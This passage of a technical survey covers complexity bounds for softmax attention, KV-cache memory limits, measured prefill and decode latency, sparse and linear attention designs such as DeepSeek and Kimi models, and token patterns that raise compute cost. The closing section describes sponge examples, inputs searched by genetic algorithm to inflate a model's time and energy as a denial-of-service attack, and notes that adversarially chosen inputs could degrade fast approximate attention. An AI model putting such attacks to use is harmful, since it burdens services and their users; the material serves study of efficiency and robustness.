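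At this threshold, scores reach the order of $\log n$, which is how far a single key's score must exceed the others for it to outweigh $n$ of them. For 131,072 tokens, $\ln n$ is 11.8, so a key that scores 11.8 above all the rest receives half the weight. Far below the threshold, attention spreads over so many tokens that no single one receives much weight.

When scores are small, a polynomial can replace the exponential. The crudest choice is $e^x \approx 1 + x$. With a single number $v_j$ as the value of each token, the sum that attention needs for query $i$ becomes

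$$\sum_j (1 + q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j = \sum_j v_j + q_i \cdot \sum_j v_j k_j$$

Neither sum on the right involves $i$, so the algorithm computes both once and reuses them for every query. Larger scores require higher-degree polynomials, which produce more such sums. Near the threshold, the method needs too many sums to save time.

*Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed the limit on the scores for any fixed $d$. For each query, the algorithm discards the keys that score far below the best one, since their combined weight is negligible. The remaining scores lie in a narrow band, where a low-degree polynomial is accurate again. If $d = 1$, the keys are plain numbers and the remaining ones form an interval in sorted order, so running totals give the required sums almost immediately. In higher dimensions, the remaining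 keys lie on one side of a plane, and summing over them takes longer as $d$ grows. The total time is $n^{2-1/d}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

The same paper's quadratic lower bound for attention holds even when $d$ grows only as fast as $2^{\Theta(\log^* n)}$, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times you must take the logarithm of $n$ to bring it down to 1. For any text that could physically exist, $\log^* n$ is at most 5.

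In November 2026, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, lowered the exponent to

$$2 - \frac{2}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1}$$

For $d = 128$, the exponent is $2 - 2/65 \approx 1.97$. The last column of the table gives the saving over $n^2$ at Llama's full context of 131,072 tokens, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Head dimension | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Exponent, Huang and Chen | Saving with the lower exponent |
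|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 131,072 times |
| 4 | 1.750 | 1.333 | 2,580 times |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.600 | 111 times |
| 16 | 1.938 | 1.778 | 14 times |
| 64 | 1.984 | 1.939 | 2.0 times |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 | 1.4 times |

With a head dimension of 128, the formula predicts half the work only once the text reaches about six billion tokens. The factors it ignores would almost certainly cancel a 1.4-fold saving. For a sample of $h$ keys, the algorithm may divide space into on the order of $h^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ cells, which is $h^{64}$ here. These algorithms are important for what they show about small dimensions, but they are not a practical replacement for FlashAttention.

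The exponent for fixed $d$ seems unlikely to improve much soon. Huang and Chen proved that a single call to an attention algorithm can find the highest-scoring key for every query, in the same dimension. That search is a geometry problem whose best known exponents date from the 1990s, so a faster attention algorithm would also improve on those.

### After the refutation of SETH

SETH is about the $k$-SAT problem, in which the task is to set $N$ true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names at most $k$ conditions on the variables, and at least one of them must hold. According to SETH, for large $k$ no algorithm does much better than trying all $2^N$ settings.

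To reduce satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, we split the formula's $N$ variables into two halves and list all $2^{N/2}$ settings of each half. Each half-setting becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 1 if the half-setting fails to satisfy that clause and 0 otherwise. Two half-settings, one from each list, together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, meaning the vectors are orthogonal. Each list has $n = 2^{N/2}$ vectors, so an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in time $n^{1.9}$ would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95N}$ time, and SETH would be false.

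In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH directly with new algorithms for $k$-SAT. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the running time as $2^{O(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ for every fixed $k$, so the exponent is below any fixed fraction of $N$ for large enough $N$.

This removes a reason to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture but doesn't disprove it. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for $k$-SAT, but the argument doesn't work in reverse. Chukhin writes that the new algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors, and that the conjecture remains open even for two lists. The proofs of the attention bounds of Alman and Song and of Gupta and colleagues use orthogonal vectors as an intermediate step, as Huang and Chen point out, so the bounds need only that conjecture. Duman Keles and colleagues also started from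 orthogonal vectors. All the quadratic bounds therefore still hold under the conjecture, though they no longer have a second assumption to support them.

That assumption is less secure than it looked a year earlier. Within weeks, researchers also refuted long-standing hypotheses about finding three numbers that sum to zero and about shortest paths in networks. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) notes that each of these refutations used an algebraic algorithm, one that adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers. Fischer also refuted the hyperclique hypothesis, from which earlier work had derived the hardness of orthogonal vectors in moderate dimension.

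Chukhin gives some evidence for the conjecture by proving unconditionally that circuits made of a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly $n^2$ gates to solve orthogonal vectors, provided the vectors are somewhat longer than $\log n$. But such circuits are very bad at arithmetic, so the proof does little to rule out another fast algebraic algorithm. If such an algorithm refuted the conjecture, it would not automatically make attention fast, but fast attention would again be possible as far as anyone knew.

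### Many heads and layers at once

The bounds so far concern one attention head, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. Computing related things together is sometimes faster than computing them separately, so an algorithm might save time by sharing work among the heads.

Saha and colleagues showed in March 2026 that computing all the heads together can't save much time in the worst case. For $n$ tokens with short vectors and $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the time has to be about $LHn^2$. Their proof uses a problem with three lists of people's calendars, where the task is to find one person from each list so that the three are never all busy in the same hour. The tokens encode the calendars from the first two lists, and each head's weights encode one calendar from the third, so each head checks one person against all pairs from the other two lists. An algorithm that computed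 the whole transformer much faster than one head at a time would therefore solve the three-list problem faster than anyone thinks possible.

The theorem assumes either SETH or the three-list version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The three-list version is still open, so this bound also still stands after October 2026, but it needs a stronger assumption than the single-head bounds do. A fast algorithm for two lists would give a fast one for three, by running it once for each vector in the third list. Nobody knows how to turn a fast three-list algorithm into a fast two-list one, so the three-list conjecture could fail while the two-list one held. The theorem also concerns algorithms that accept any weights, so a shortcut that worked for one trained model would not contradict it.

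A separate bound in the same paper needs no conjecture. When each token's vector has as many numbers as the text has tokens, the bound puts the number of arithmetic operations at about $LHn^{\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication. The bound holds only if $\omega$ is greater than 2, which was unknown in March. OpenAI has since proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Attention therefore takes more than $n^2$ operations per head in this case, but the case doesn't cover long prompts, which have far more tokens than numbers in each vector.

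### Memory for the KV cache

*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that any method for generating tokens with attention needs memory of order $nd$ bits once $d$ is at least of order $\log n$. This holds even if the method may make random choices, fail one time in ten and return approximate outputs.

The argument treats the cache as a message. A sender has a table of $n$ rows of $d$ bits each. The sender feeds the method $n$ tokens whose values are the rows and whose keys are almost perpendicular, then gives the cache to a receiver. To read row $i$, the receiver submits key $i$, multiplied by a number of order $\log n$, as a query. The softmax puts nearly all the weight on token $i$, and the output is row $i$. The receiver can recover any of the table's bits this way, so the cache must hold about $nd$ bits.

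The theorem rules out a cache that grows more slowly than the text, but it allows a cache much smaller than those used now. For each key-value head, Llama stores 4,096 bits per token, because a key and a value together contain 256 numbers of 16 bits each. The theorem's lower bound is on the order of 128 bits per token, so a cache 32 times smaller would not contradict it.

The hard case in the proof needs queries that line up almost exactly with one key, which real models seem to avoid. In October 2026, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, measured the angles between queries and keys in three models with 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1. They left out the first token, which tends to attract weight whatever it is. The remaining cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) mostly lay in a limited range around zero.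 If they all lie between $a$ and $b$, no token can take too large a share of the attention, and a random sample of about

$$e^{(b-a)R^2}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{r_k r_q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

tokens can stand in for the rest. Here $r_k$ and $r_q$ are the greatest lengths of the keys and queries. For the ranges typical of these models, no other way of choosing tokens before seeing the query does much better. This helps to explain why random sampling competes well with more elaborate methods of shrinking the cache.

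Chen and colleagues give typical lengths of 15 to 20 and estimate the formula's exponent at about $0.6R^2$ in practice. With lengths of 15 and a head dimension of 128, the formula gives roughly 150,000 tokens before constant factors, compared with more than 400 million under the older worst-case formula, $e^{R^2}$. But 150,000 is still more than Llama's context limit, so the guarantee would require keeping every token. The result also covers only methods that keep some tokens and drop others, not those that store every token less precisely.

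Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026) reached a related conclusion in *The risk of KV cache compression*. Once attention can focus sharply on individual tokens, a compression method needs information about future queries to beat random sampling in all cases, no matter how redundant the cache is. A service has little of this information when it compresses a long document before the user has asked about it.

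### Ways around the bounds

None of these theorems limits how far constant factors can be reduced, and constant factors matter more than exponents at current input lengths. FlashAttention, for example, saves time without changing the exponent. Even if attention took no computation, Llama's prefill arithmetic would fall by only 14% at 10,000 tokens, though by 68% at the full context length.

The proofs also let an adversary choose the queries, keys and values freely, whereas a user chooses only tokens, which the model's learned matrices turn into vectors. Whether any prompt can produce the hard cases in a trained model is a separate question. The answer doesn't affect the speed of exact attention, but it would matter to a service that used a fast approximation. If the conjecture holds, any such method must become slow or inaccurate on some inputs. A method with a fixed running time can only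 become inaccurate, so an attacker who found those inputs would make its answers worse without changing the latency.

Developers can also train a model with restricted attention from the start, for example by letting each token attend to only a few thousand neighbours. Such a model never learned to depend on full attention, so what matters is the quality of its answers. The theorems imply nothing about that quality, because they only concern how closely a method approximates full attention.

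Other architectures replace softmax attention with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token, so their running time grows linearly with the length of the text. The bounds on attention don't apply to them because they compute something else. But Haris and Onak's memory argument applies to any system that has to reproduce an arbitrary earlier passage on request. A fixed-size summary can't contain every detail of a text that keeps growing, so such a model has to discard some details before the user has specified which ones are needed.

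## Measured latency as inputs grow

The operation counts imply that time to first token should stay nearly flat for very short prompts, rise in proportion to length for ordinary ones, and curve upwards at tens of thousands of tokens. Timings on real machines confirm the first two predictions. The evidence about longer prompts comes mostly from calculations for models with full attention.

### Time to first token

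*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) reports timings of single prompts on an A100. The first token took about 17 ms with 100 input tokens and 103 ms with 1,600, so sixteen times as much text took only six times as long, because a short prompt leaves much of the GPU idle. The A100's throughput rose until it was processing 800 to 1,600 tokens at once, then levelled off at 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second. Under the roofline model, the rate should level off much earlier, at 150 to 200 tokens depending on the version of the A100. Fixed delays, such as the time to start each small program on the GPU, probably explain part of the gap.

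The same tests included a GroqRack, a rack of accelerators from the chip company Groq. It took 252 ms for 100 tokens and 4,072 ms for 1,600, so latency grew almost exactly in proportion to input length. The GroqRack was far slower than the GPU and had no idle capacity that a longer prompt could use.

*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports timings for longer prompts on the Spark, a desktop computer. Up to 8,192 tokens, a straight line fitted the time to first token with an $R^2$ of at least 0.986, where 1 is a perfect fit. This fit doesn't rule out the quadratic term. A straight line through Llama-3.1-8B's operation counts at 128, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens has an $R^2$ of 0.999, even though those counts include the quadratic term. At 8,192 tokens, attention makes up only 12% of the arithmetic.

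Adding a second machine helped long prompts more than short ones. Each Spark held half of the layers, so the first could start on the next chunk of the prompt while the second finished the previous chunk. With $k$ chunks, the ideal time is $(k+1)/(2k)$ of the single-machine time. The software used chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives 0.75 for 4,096 tokens and 0.625 for 8,192. The measured ratios were 0.76–0.84 and 0.63–0.69. A prompt of 1,024 tokens fits in one chunk, so the second machine does not speed it up.

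The other way to use two machines is to split every layer between them. This cut the time for 8,192 tokens to between 0.60 and 0.82 of the original. But it requires 64 exchanges of data per pass through Llama-3.1-8B, which take about 41 ms for a 128-token prompt. One Spark processes that whole prompt in 37 to 86 ms, depending on the number format. The same model can therefore have latency curves with different slopes on different set-ups.

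Inefficient software can make quadratic growth appear at much shorter input lengths. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes running a modern model on a very old graphics card. Prefill ran at 114 tokens a second with a 2,000-token prompt but only 21 with 10,000 tokens. Prefill time therefore rose from about 18 seconds to 476, a 27-fold increase for five times the length, which is slightly worse than quadratic. At the longer length, a single attention routine took over 90% of the time. The developers replaced it with a version built on matrix multiplication, which the old card handles much better, even though the new version also computes scores for later tokens and then discards them.

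None of these timings reaches 61,000 tokens, where Llama's attention arithmetic overtakes the rest. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) gives a formula for prefill in a 32-layer model that can be extended to such lengths:

$$t_{\text{prefill}} \approx 3.18 \times 10^{-4}\,n + 1.17 \times 10^{-8}\,n^2 \text{ seconds}$$

plus a constant. The formula summarises a theoretical latency model, not timings. Its two terms are equal at about 27,000 tokens, less than half of the figure from Llama's operation count. One reason may be that the model counts the time for moving data as well as for arithmetic, and assumes that the two never overlap.

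| System | Input tokens | Increase in length | Increase in time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100 to 1,600 | 16 times | 6 times | Timed |
| GroqRack | 100 to 1,600 | 16 times | 16 times | Timed |
| 2011 graphics card, original software | 2,000 to 10,000 | 5 times | 27 times | Timed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 times | 23 times | Operation count |
| *Small Talk, Big Impact* | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 times | 34 times | Theoretical latency model |

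### Time per output token

The H100 decode times from Yao and colleagues, 5 ms per step at 5,000 tokens and 25 ms at 500,000, were almost certainly calculated rather than measured. Dividing the combined size of the weights and cache by a bandwidth of 3 TB/s gives 5.5 and 25 ms. Since the published times were almost certainly produced the same way, their close agreement with the roofline model isn't independent evidence for it.

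*Small Talk, Big Impact* also gives a calculated formula for decode time, in which each step takes 26 ms plus 0.33 microseconds per input token. A step therefore takes about 28 ms at 5,000 tokens and 59 ms at 100,000. These times are much longer than the H100 figures, but they grow with input length in a similar way. The part that depends on length equals the fixed part at 79,000 tokens, compared with 122,500 for Llama under the roofline model.

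In both calculations, a step takes nearly the same time throughout a conversation of a few thousand tokens. A user is unlikely to notice a slowdown unless the context is very long or the server is batching many requests.

### Energy per request

Energy measurements give a better test of the formulas, though only for short texts. Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, measured the energy use of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2. They varied the input and output lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens and fitted a formula for the energy per output token. Multiplying it by the number of output tokens gives the energy of the whole request:

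$$E = \theta_0 m + \theta_1 n^2 + \theta_2 nm + \theta_3 n + \theta_4 m^2 + \theta_5$$

$n$ is the number of input tokens, $m$ is the number of output tokens, and each $\theta$ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The terms match the operation counts, with $n$ and $m$ covering work with the weights, $n^2$ covering attention in prefill, and $nm$ and $m^2$ covering attention to the growing cache in decode. The formula's average error was 1.79%. A good fit is less surprising with six adjustable constants, but a formula simply proportional to token counts would leave out all three attention terms.

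Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also found that the least efficient combination of lengths used 33.41 times as much energy per output token as the most efficient one. A request with a long input and a very short output uses a lot of energy per output token because the energy of prefill is divided among only a few tokens. Asking for a longer answer lowers the energy per token but increases the total, so estimates of the damage from resource-intensive requests should use total energy.

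### Moving the cache to slower memory

When GPU memory runs short, a service can move the cache to the server's main memory and copy it back when the user returns. This avoids repeating the prefill, but copying the cache back can take far longer than processing the new question.

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* measured this on a server with eight H100s. One of the models was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. With about 65,000 tokens in the stored cache and 64 new ones, copying the cache took 86 times as long as computation and accounted for 99% of the delay. The cache takes up 192 KB per token, or about 12.5 GB in total, and copying it at the measured 15 GB per second takes 0.8 seconds. With 8,000 stored tokens and 128 new ones, copying still took 88% of the time.

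Copying became the bottleneck at about 1 stored token per new token, compared with the ratio of about 8 predicted from hardware specifications. For the dense Llama-3.1-70B, the predicted ratio was 14 and the measured ratio was 2. Using the real transfer speed instead of the nominal one lowered the two predictions to 1.8 and 3.3. Ratios in ordinary use are far higher. The median was 100 in a collection of chatbot conversations and 5,000 in questions about books and film scripts. In tests with these two workloads, the GPUs drew on average only 28% and 22% of their maximum power because they spent so much time waiting.

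Loading the cache from disk is slower still. In *HillInfer*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied personal computers whose memory was too small for the cache. For eight requests to the Qwen-7B model, each with 12,000 tokens of context, moving 20–30% of the cache from a solid-state drive could take more than two seconds. Some methods reassess at every decode step which tokens matter, so this delay can recur for every output token. *HillInfer* instead used a drive with its own processor to assess the tokens where they were stored, which made inference up to 8.56 times faster than earlier systems.

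Earlier text adds to the latency of a follow-up question even if the cache for that text is already on the GPU. In the latency model of *LAPS* (2026), the new tokens attend to the whole history, which adds both arithmetic and memory reads.

A smaller cache would shorten every transfer, but shrinking a trained model's cache can seriously damage its output in ways that common quality scores miss. Yao and colleagues tested a method that drops three quarters of the cache. A score based on word overlap stayed above 75% of its original level, but the share of outputs in a valid format fell almost to zero on a coding task, and accuracy fell below 10% on a task that required exact function calls. Errors accumulated as the output grew. At each step, the model gave the original next token about 98% of its original probability on average, but after 250 tokens the probability of producing the original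 sequence had fallen about 400-fold. Their system, VeriCache, drafts tokens with the small cache and checks them with the full one. It produced the same outputs as the full cache at up to four times the throughput.

### Sliding windows

Another approach is to train the model from the start with an attention design that needs less computation. In the simplest design, a sliding window, each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens, so the service can discard older tokens from the cache.

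Text from before the window can still have some influence. A token's vector in one layer contains information from the window before it in the layer below, so information can travel roughly $w$ tokens further with each layer, or about $L \times w$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that a server that has lost the preceding model's window caches must therefore process the last $L \times w$ tokens again to rebuild them exactly.

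If every layer of Llama-3.1-8B had a window of 2,048 tokens, processing a full prompt of 131,072 tokens would take about 2,245 trillion operations instead of 6,609 trillion, a reduction by a factor of 2.9. The cache would shrink from 17.2 GB to 0.27 GB, and the remaining arithmetic would grow only linearly with length. But information from the start of the document, such as a name or number, would have to pass through many layers to reach the end and could easily be lost. Developers therefore usually combine windows with another mechanism that covers the whole text.

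### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but reads only a small part of it for each token. The difficulty is choosing that part without first computing attention over the whole text. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, using little computation. The main attention then reads only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens.

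*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds compression. The model first merges every $m$ neighbouring tokens into one cache entry, using learned weights, so the indexer has fewer entries to score. For the token at position $t$ and the merged entry $s$, the score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\ q_{t,h}\cdot K_s)$$

where $h$ runs over the indexer's heads, $w_{t,h}$ is a learned weight for each head, and $q$ and $K$ are small queries and keys made for this purpose. The score needs no exponentials, and the hardware can compute it with four-bit numbers. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries without selecting any. Both kinds of layer also have a sliding window, partly because a token can't otherwise see its neighbours within the group that is still being merged.

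The main attention now reads a fixed number of entries, but the indexer still scores every entry. Over a prompt of $n$ tokens, it computes about $n^2/(2m)$ scores, so the computation still grows quadratically, but with a much smaller constant.

DeepSeek estimates that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of a cache for grouped-query attention of the kind Llama uses.

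In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, several layers share one cache and can also share the indexer's selection. In the upper half of the network, later indexers search only among candidates selected by an earlier one. The main cache uses 890 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a million tokens need 0.9 GB instead of 131 GB.

According to DeepSeek's operation count, extending the context from 4,000 to one million tokens increases the arithmetic in a decode step by only a quarter. For Llama, the same extension would multiply it by about 31. But DeepSeek's count weights a four-bit operation at a quarter of a sixteen-bit one, so if the new indexer runs on four-bit numbers, as V4's does, the raw number of operations grows by more than a quarter. The comparison also doesn't directly measure latency, since decode time usually depends on memory traffic.

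Prefill computation still grows at least in proportion to input length. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 of the 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. This reduces the parameters used per token from 16 billion to 8 billion and nearly halves the prefill arithmetic. Even so, for a prompt of one million tokens, multiplying by the weights alone takes about 16,000 trillion operations, or 16 seconds at the H100's peak 16-bit speed.

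V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash overall, but it is almost twice the size and was trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new attention design. DeepSeek reports that storing the cache in four-bit numbers caused only marginal losses.

In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Millidge (2026) tries to remove the indexer's quadratic cost as well by arranging the keys in a tree of summaries. If each summary covers 100 entries on the level below, a million keys need 10,000 summaries, and those need 100 at the top. A query scores the top 100, opens the highest-scoring ones and works downwards, so it never examines most of the text. An existing model can learn to use the tree with about a billion tokens of training, and Millidge found that it kept its performance on retrieval, reasoning and coding tasks. The main risk is that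 a summary hides an important detail and the search never opens that branch. The predicted advantage beyond one million tokens comes from a performance model rather than timings.

### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention gives up the per-token cache altogether. Each head keeps a table of numbers $S$ of fixed size and updates it whenever a token arrives. In Kimi Delta Attention, a version from the Chinese company Moonshot, the update for a token with key $k$ and value $v$ is

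$$S \leftarrow S' + \beta\,k\,(v - S'^{\top}k)^{\top}, \qquad S' = DS$$

The matrix $D$ shrinks each row of the table by its own factor, so old information fades. The table currently returns $S'^{\top}k$ for the key $k$. The update compares this with the new value $v$ and writes a share $\beta$ of the difference into the table. If the table already returns $v$, this step adds nothing. To read the table, the model multiplies it by a query instead of a key.

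*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the size of the table as 128 × 128 numbers per head, which is as much as the keys and values of 64 tokens would take up in an ordinary head. The table is still that size after a million tokens. Only 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another in 128 dimensions, so as the text grows, the stored values increasingly interfere and looking one up returns a mixture of several. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that basic linear attention has lower general quality than softmax attention and is worse at finding information in long texts.

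Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers. Moonshot's experimental Kimi Linear of 2025 used linear attention in three of every four attention layers. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, this cut memory use by up to 75% and increased output speed by up to six times at one million tokens. The memory saving is expected if only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache. Reading a quarter of the cache can make a step at most about four times faster, so the rest of the speed-up probably comes from larger batches. Moonshot also trained a full-attention model with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on all the tasks Moonshot tested.

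Linear attention improves throughput little on short texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which its throughput advantage began at about 8,000 tokens. The operation counts for Llama are consistent with this, since attention is still a small share of the arithmetic at that length.

On very long inputs, the full-attention layers again account for most of the computation. If three quarters of Llama's layers used linear attention, the point where attention accounts for half of the prefill arithmetic would move from 61,000 to about 245,000 tokens, ignoring the small computational cost of the linear layers. Beyond that, growth would again be mostly quadratic. The LessWrong post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* disputes that Kimi Linear, DeepSeek's sparse attention or Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, has solved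 the problem of computational cost. The operation counts support this objection for the first two, although cutting the computation to a quarter or less makes a large difference to a service.

Some developers replace the full-attention layers with sliding windows. Memory use then stays constant, but the model has no exact record of older text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) instead looks up only the most recent token whose key exactly matches the query. Prefill time then grows linearly until the lookup table is nearly full, but the language models are still much lower in quality than softmax transformers.

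### Which models use these designs

By late 2026, efficient attention had become common in large open-weight models. Like DeepSeek's models, A.X K2 uses sparse attention with a fixed budget of tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a supported context of 256,000 tokens and gives a retrieval result at 512,000. A.X K2's developers don't claim to support the longer length, because the test measures whether a model can find a planted fact, not whether it understands the text.

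Among the hybrids, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that fades a head's whole table at one rate instead of row by row. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, and reports that switching to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B uses Kimi Delta Attention, with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits a hybrid design with extending the model's usable context from 128,000 to one million tokens.

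The largest example is Kimi K3, which has about three trillion parameters and appeared in July 2026. Three quarters of its attention layers are linear, and the rest use a version of latent attention. Its trillion-parameter predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot's evidence at one million tokens consists of benchmark scores. These scores don't show whether the model spreads its attention as intended over such a long text.

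Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published the attention designs of their current flagship models, so outsiders can't use a formula to work out how the compute a request needs grows with input length.

### Subquadratic's claims

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, has made the boldest claims in this area. In May 2026 it launched SubQ, a model that selects which tokens to read by their content, as DeepSeek's models do. But Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) describes the model's sparse attention as scaling linearly, meaning that the total cost grows only in proportion to input length.

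Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) reports that at one million tokens, the model needed 64.5 times less compute than dense attention and ran 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2. At 12 million tokens, it examined only 0.13% of all token pairs, about 770 times fewer than dense attention. This is consistent with linear growth, because a linear method's advantage over a quadratic one should grow in proportion to input length, and 12 times 64.5 is 774.

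The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported that Appen, which evaluates AI models, had run tests at Subquadratic's request. The results included the 56-fold speed advantage and a score of 89.7% on a difficult coding benchmark. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. Only a handful of customers had access at that point. Subquadratic had started from another developer's open-weight model and replaced its attention mechanism. This is common practice and doesn't affect the speed figures, but much of the model's general ability may come from the original training.

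The 56-fold speedup is relative to FlashAttention-2, which dates from 2023, and later versions are faster on recent GPUs. The figure also covers only attention, and a model spends part of its time on other work. Going by operation counts, making attention in Llama-3.1-8B 56 times faster would make its whole prefill about 13 times faster at one million tokens.

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic released a newer model with a context of four million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a time to first token of 10.28 seconds at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million. The time grew close to linearly, increasing 4.4-fold for four times the input. Llama's operation count would grow more than 15-fold over the same range.

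These times show that the service doesn't slow down quadratically at such lengths, but not whether it always selects the right tokens. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues present the method in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* as a way to reason over complete code repositories and document collections, which requires more than finding one planted fact. Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a benchmark that also tests tracing and combining information, and 68% on LongBench V2, a test of reasoning over long documents. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, a truly subquadratic method must give different results from full attention on some inputs, though these may be rare in ordinary use.

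## Token patterns that cost more at the same text length

A dense transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for any two inputs with the same number of tokens. Two texts with the same number of characters can take different amounts of time because one may split into more tokens. The service may also use a shortcut, such as running only part of the model for each token, that saves less time on one text than on the other.

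### How a tokenizer splits text

Most language models split text by byte-pair encoding. Developers start with single characters, or single bytes in most current models, and go through a large sample of text. They repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. Suppose the sample is "the then the this". The pair "t" and "h" occurs four times, more than any other, so "th" becomes a token. Then "th" and "e" occur together three times, so "the" becomes a token too. If training stops there, the same three letters give one, two or three tokens depending on their order:

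| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | 1 |
| eth | e + th | 2 |
| het | h + e + t | 3 |

Real tokenizers learn tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, while a misspelling, a rare name or a run of random characters breaks into several.

A tokenizer that starts from bytes can produce at most one token per byte of text. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 10,000 ordinary model responses into the smallest possible units and got 4.55 times as many tokens on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, the same increase would raise the minimum prefill time of a 10,000-token text from 0.19 to 1.3 seconds. This is almost a sevenfold increase because attention computation grows with the square of the token count. A character limit on requests therefore still allows several times the usual work, which a token limit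 would prevent.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. They searched for inputs of a fixed size that make a model use as much time or energy as possible, and called them sponge examples because they soak up energy.

One search for these token patterns used a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with a pool of random strings and measures the resources the model uses to process each one. The tenth that require the most become parents of the next generation, which combines their parts and adds random changes. The search can use the model's internals or response times alone.

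The table compares the resulting strings with ordinary text of the same length on a GPU. The first two tasks used RoBERTa, a model that processes text but doesn't generate any.

| Task | Characters | Time, random strings | Time, sponge examples | Energy, sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 50 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 10 times | 21 times | 27 times |
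| English to French | 15 | 2.5 times | 3.9 times | 4.3 times |
| English to German | 15 | 1.5 times | 24 times | 28 times |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.5 times | 23 times | 26 times |

Fifteen characters give about fifteen tokens at most, which is too few to explain the largest slowdowns. The 24-fold increase in translation time must come mainly from longer output. The effect of tokenisation is clearer in the sentence-judging task, which has no output to lengthen and took 1.3 times as long. The pronoun task is an exception, probably because the usual set-up runs the model separately on each phrase the pronoun might refer to.

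The study's original abstract, on the page for the University of Cambridge talk *Sponge Examples*, gives an energy increase of 10 to 200 times. The revised paper of May 2021 puts the increase at about 30 times, although one translation test reached 41. Strings found on one translation model also raised the inference cost of others, but by much less, typically doubling or tripling it.

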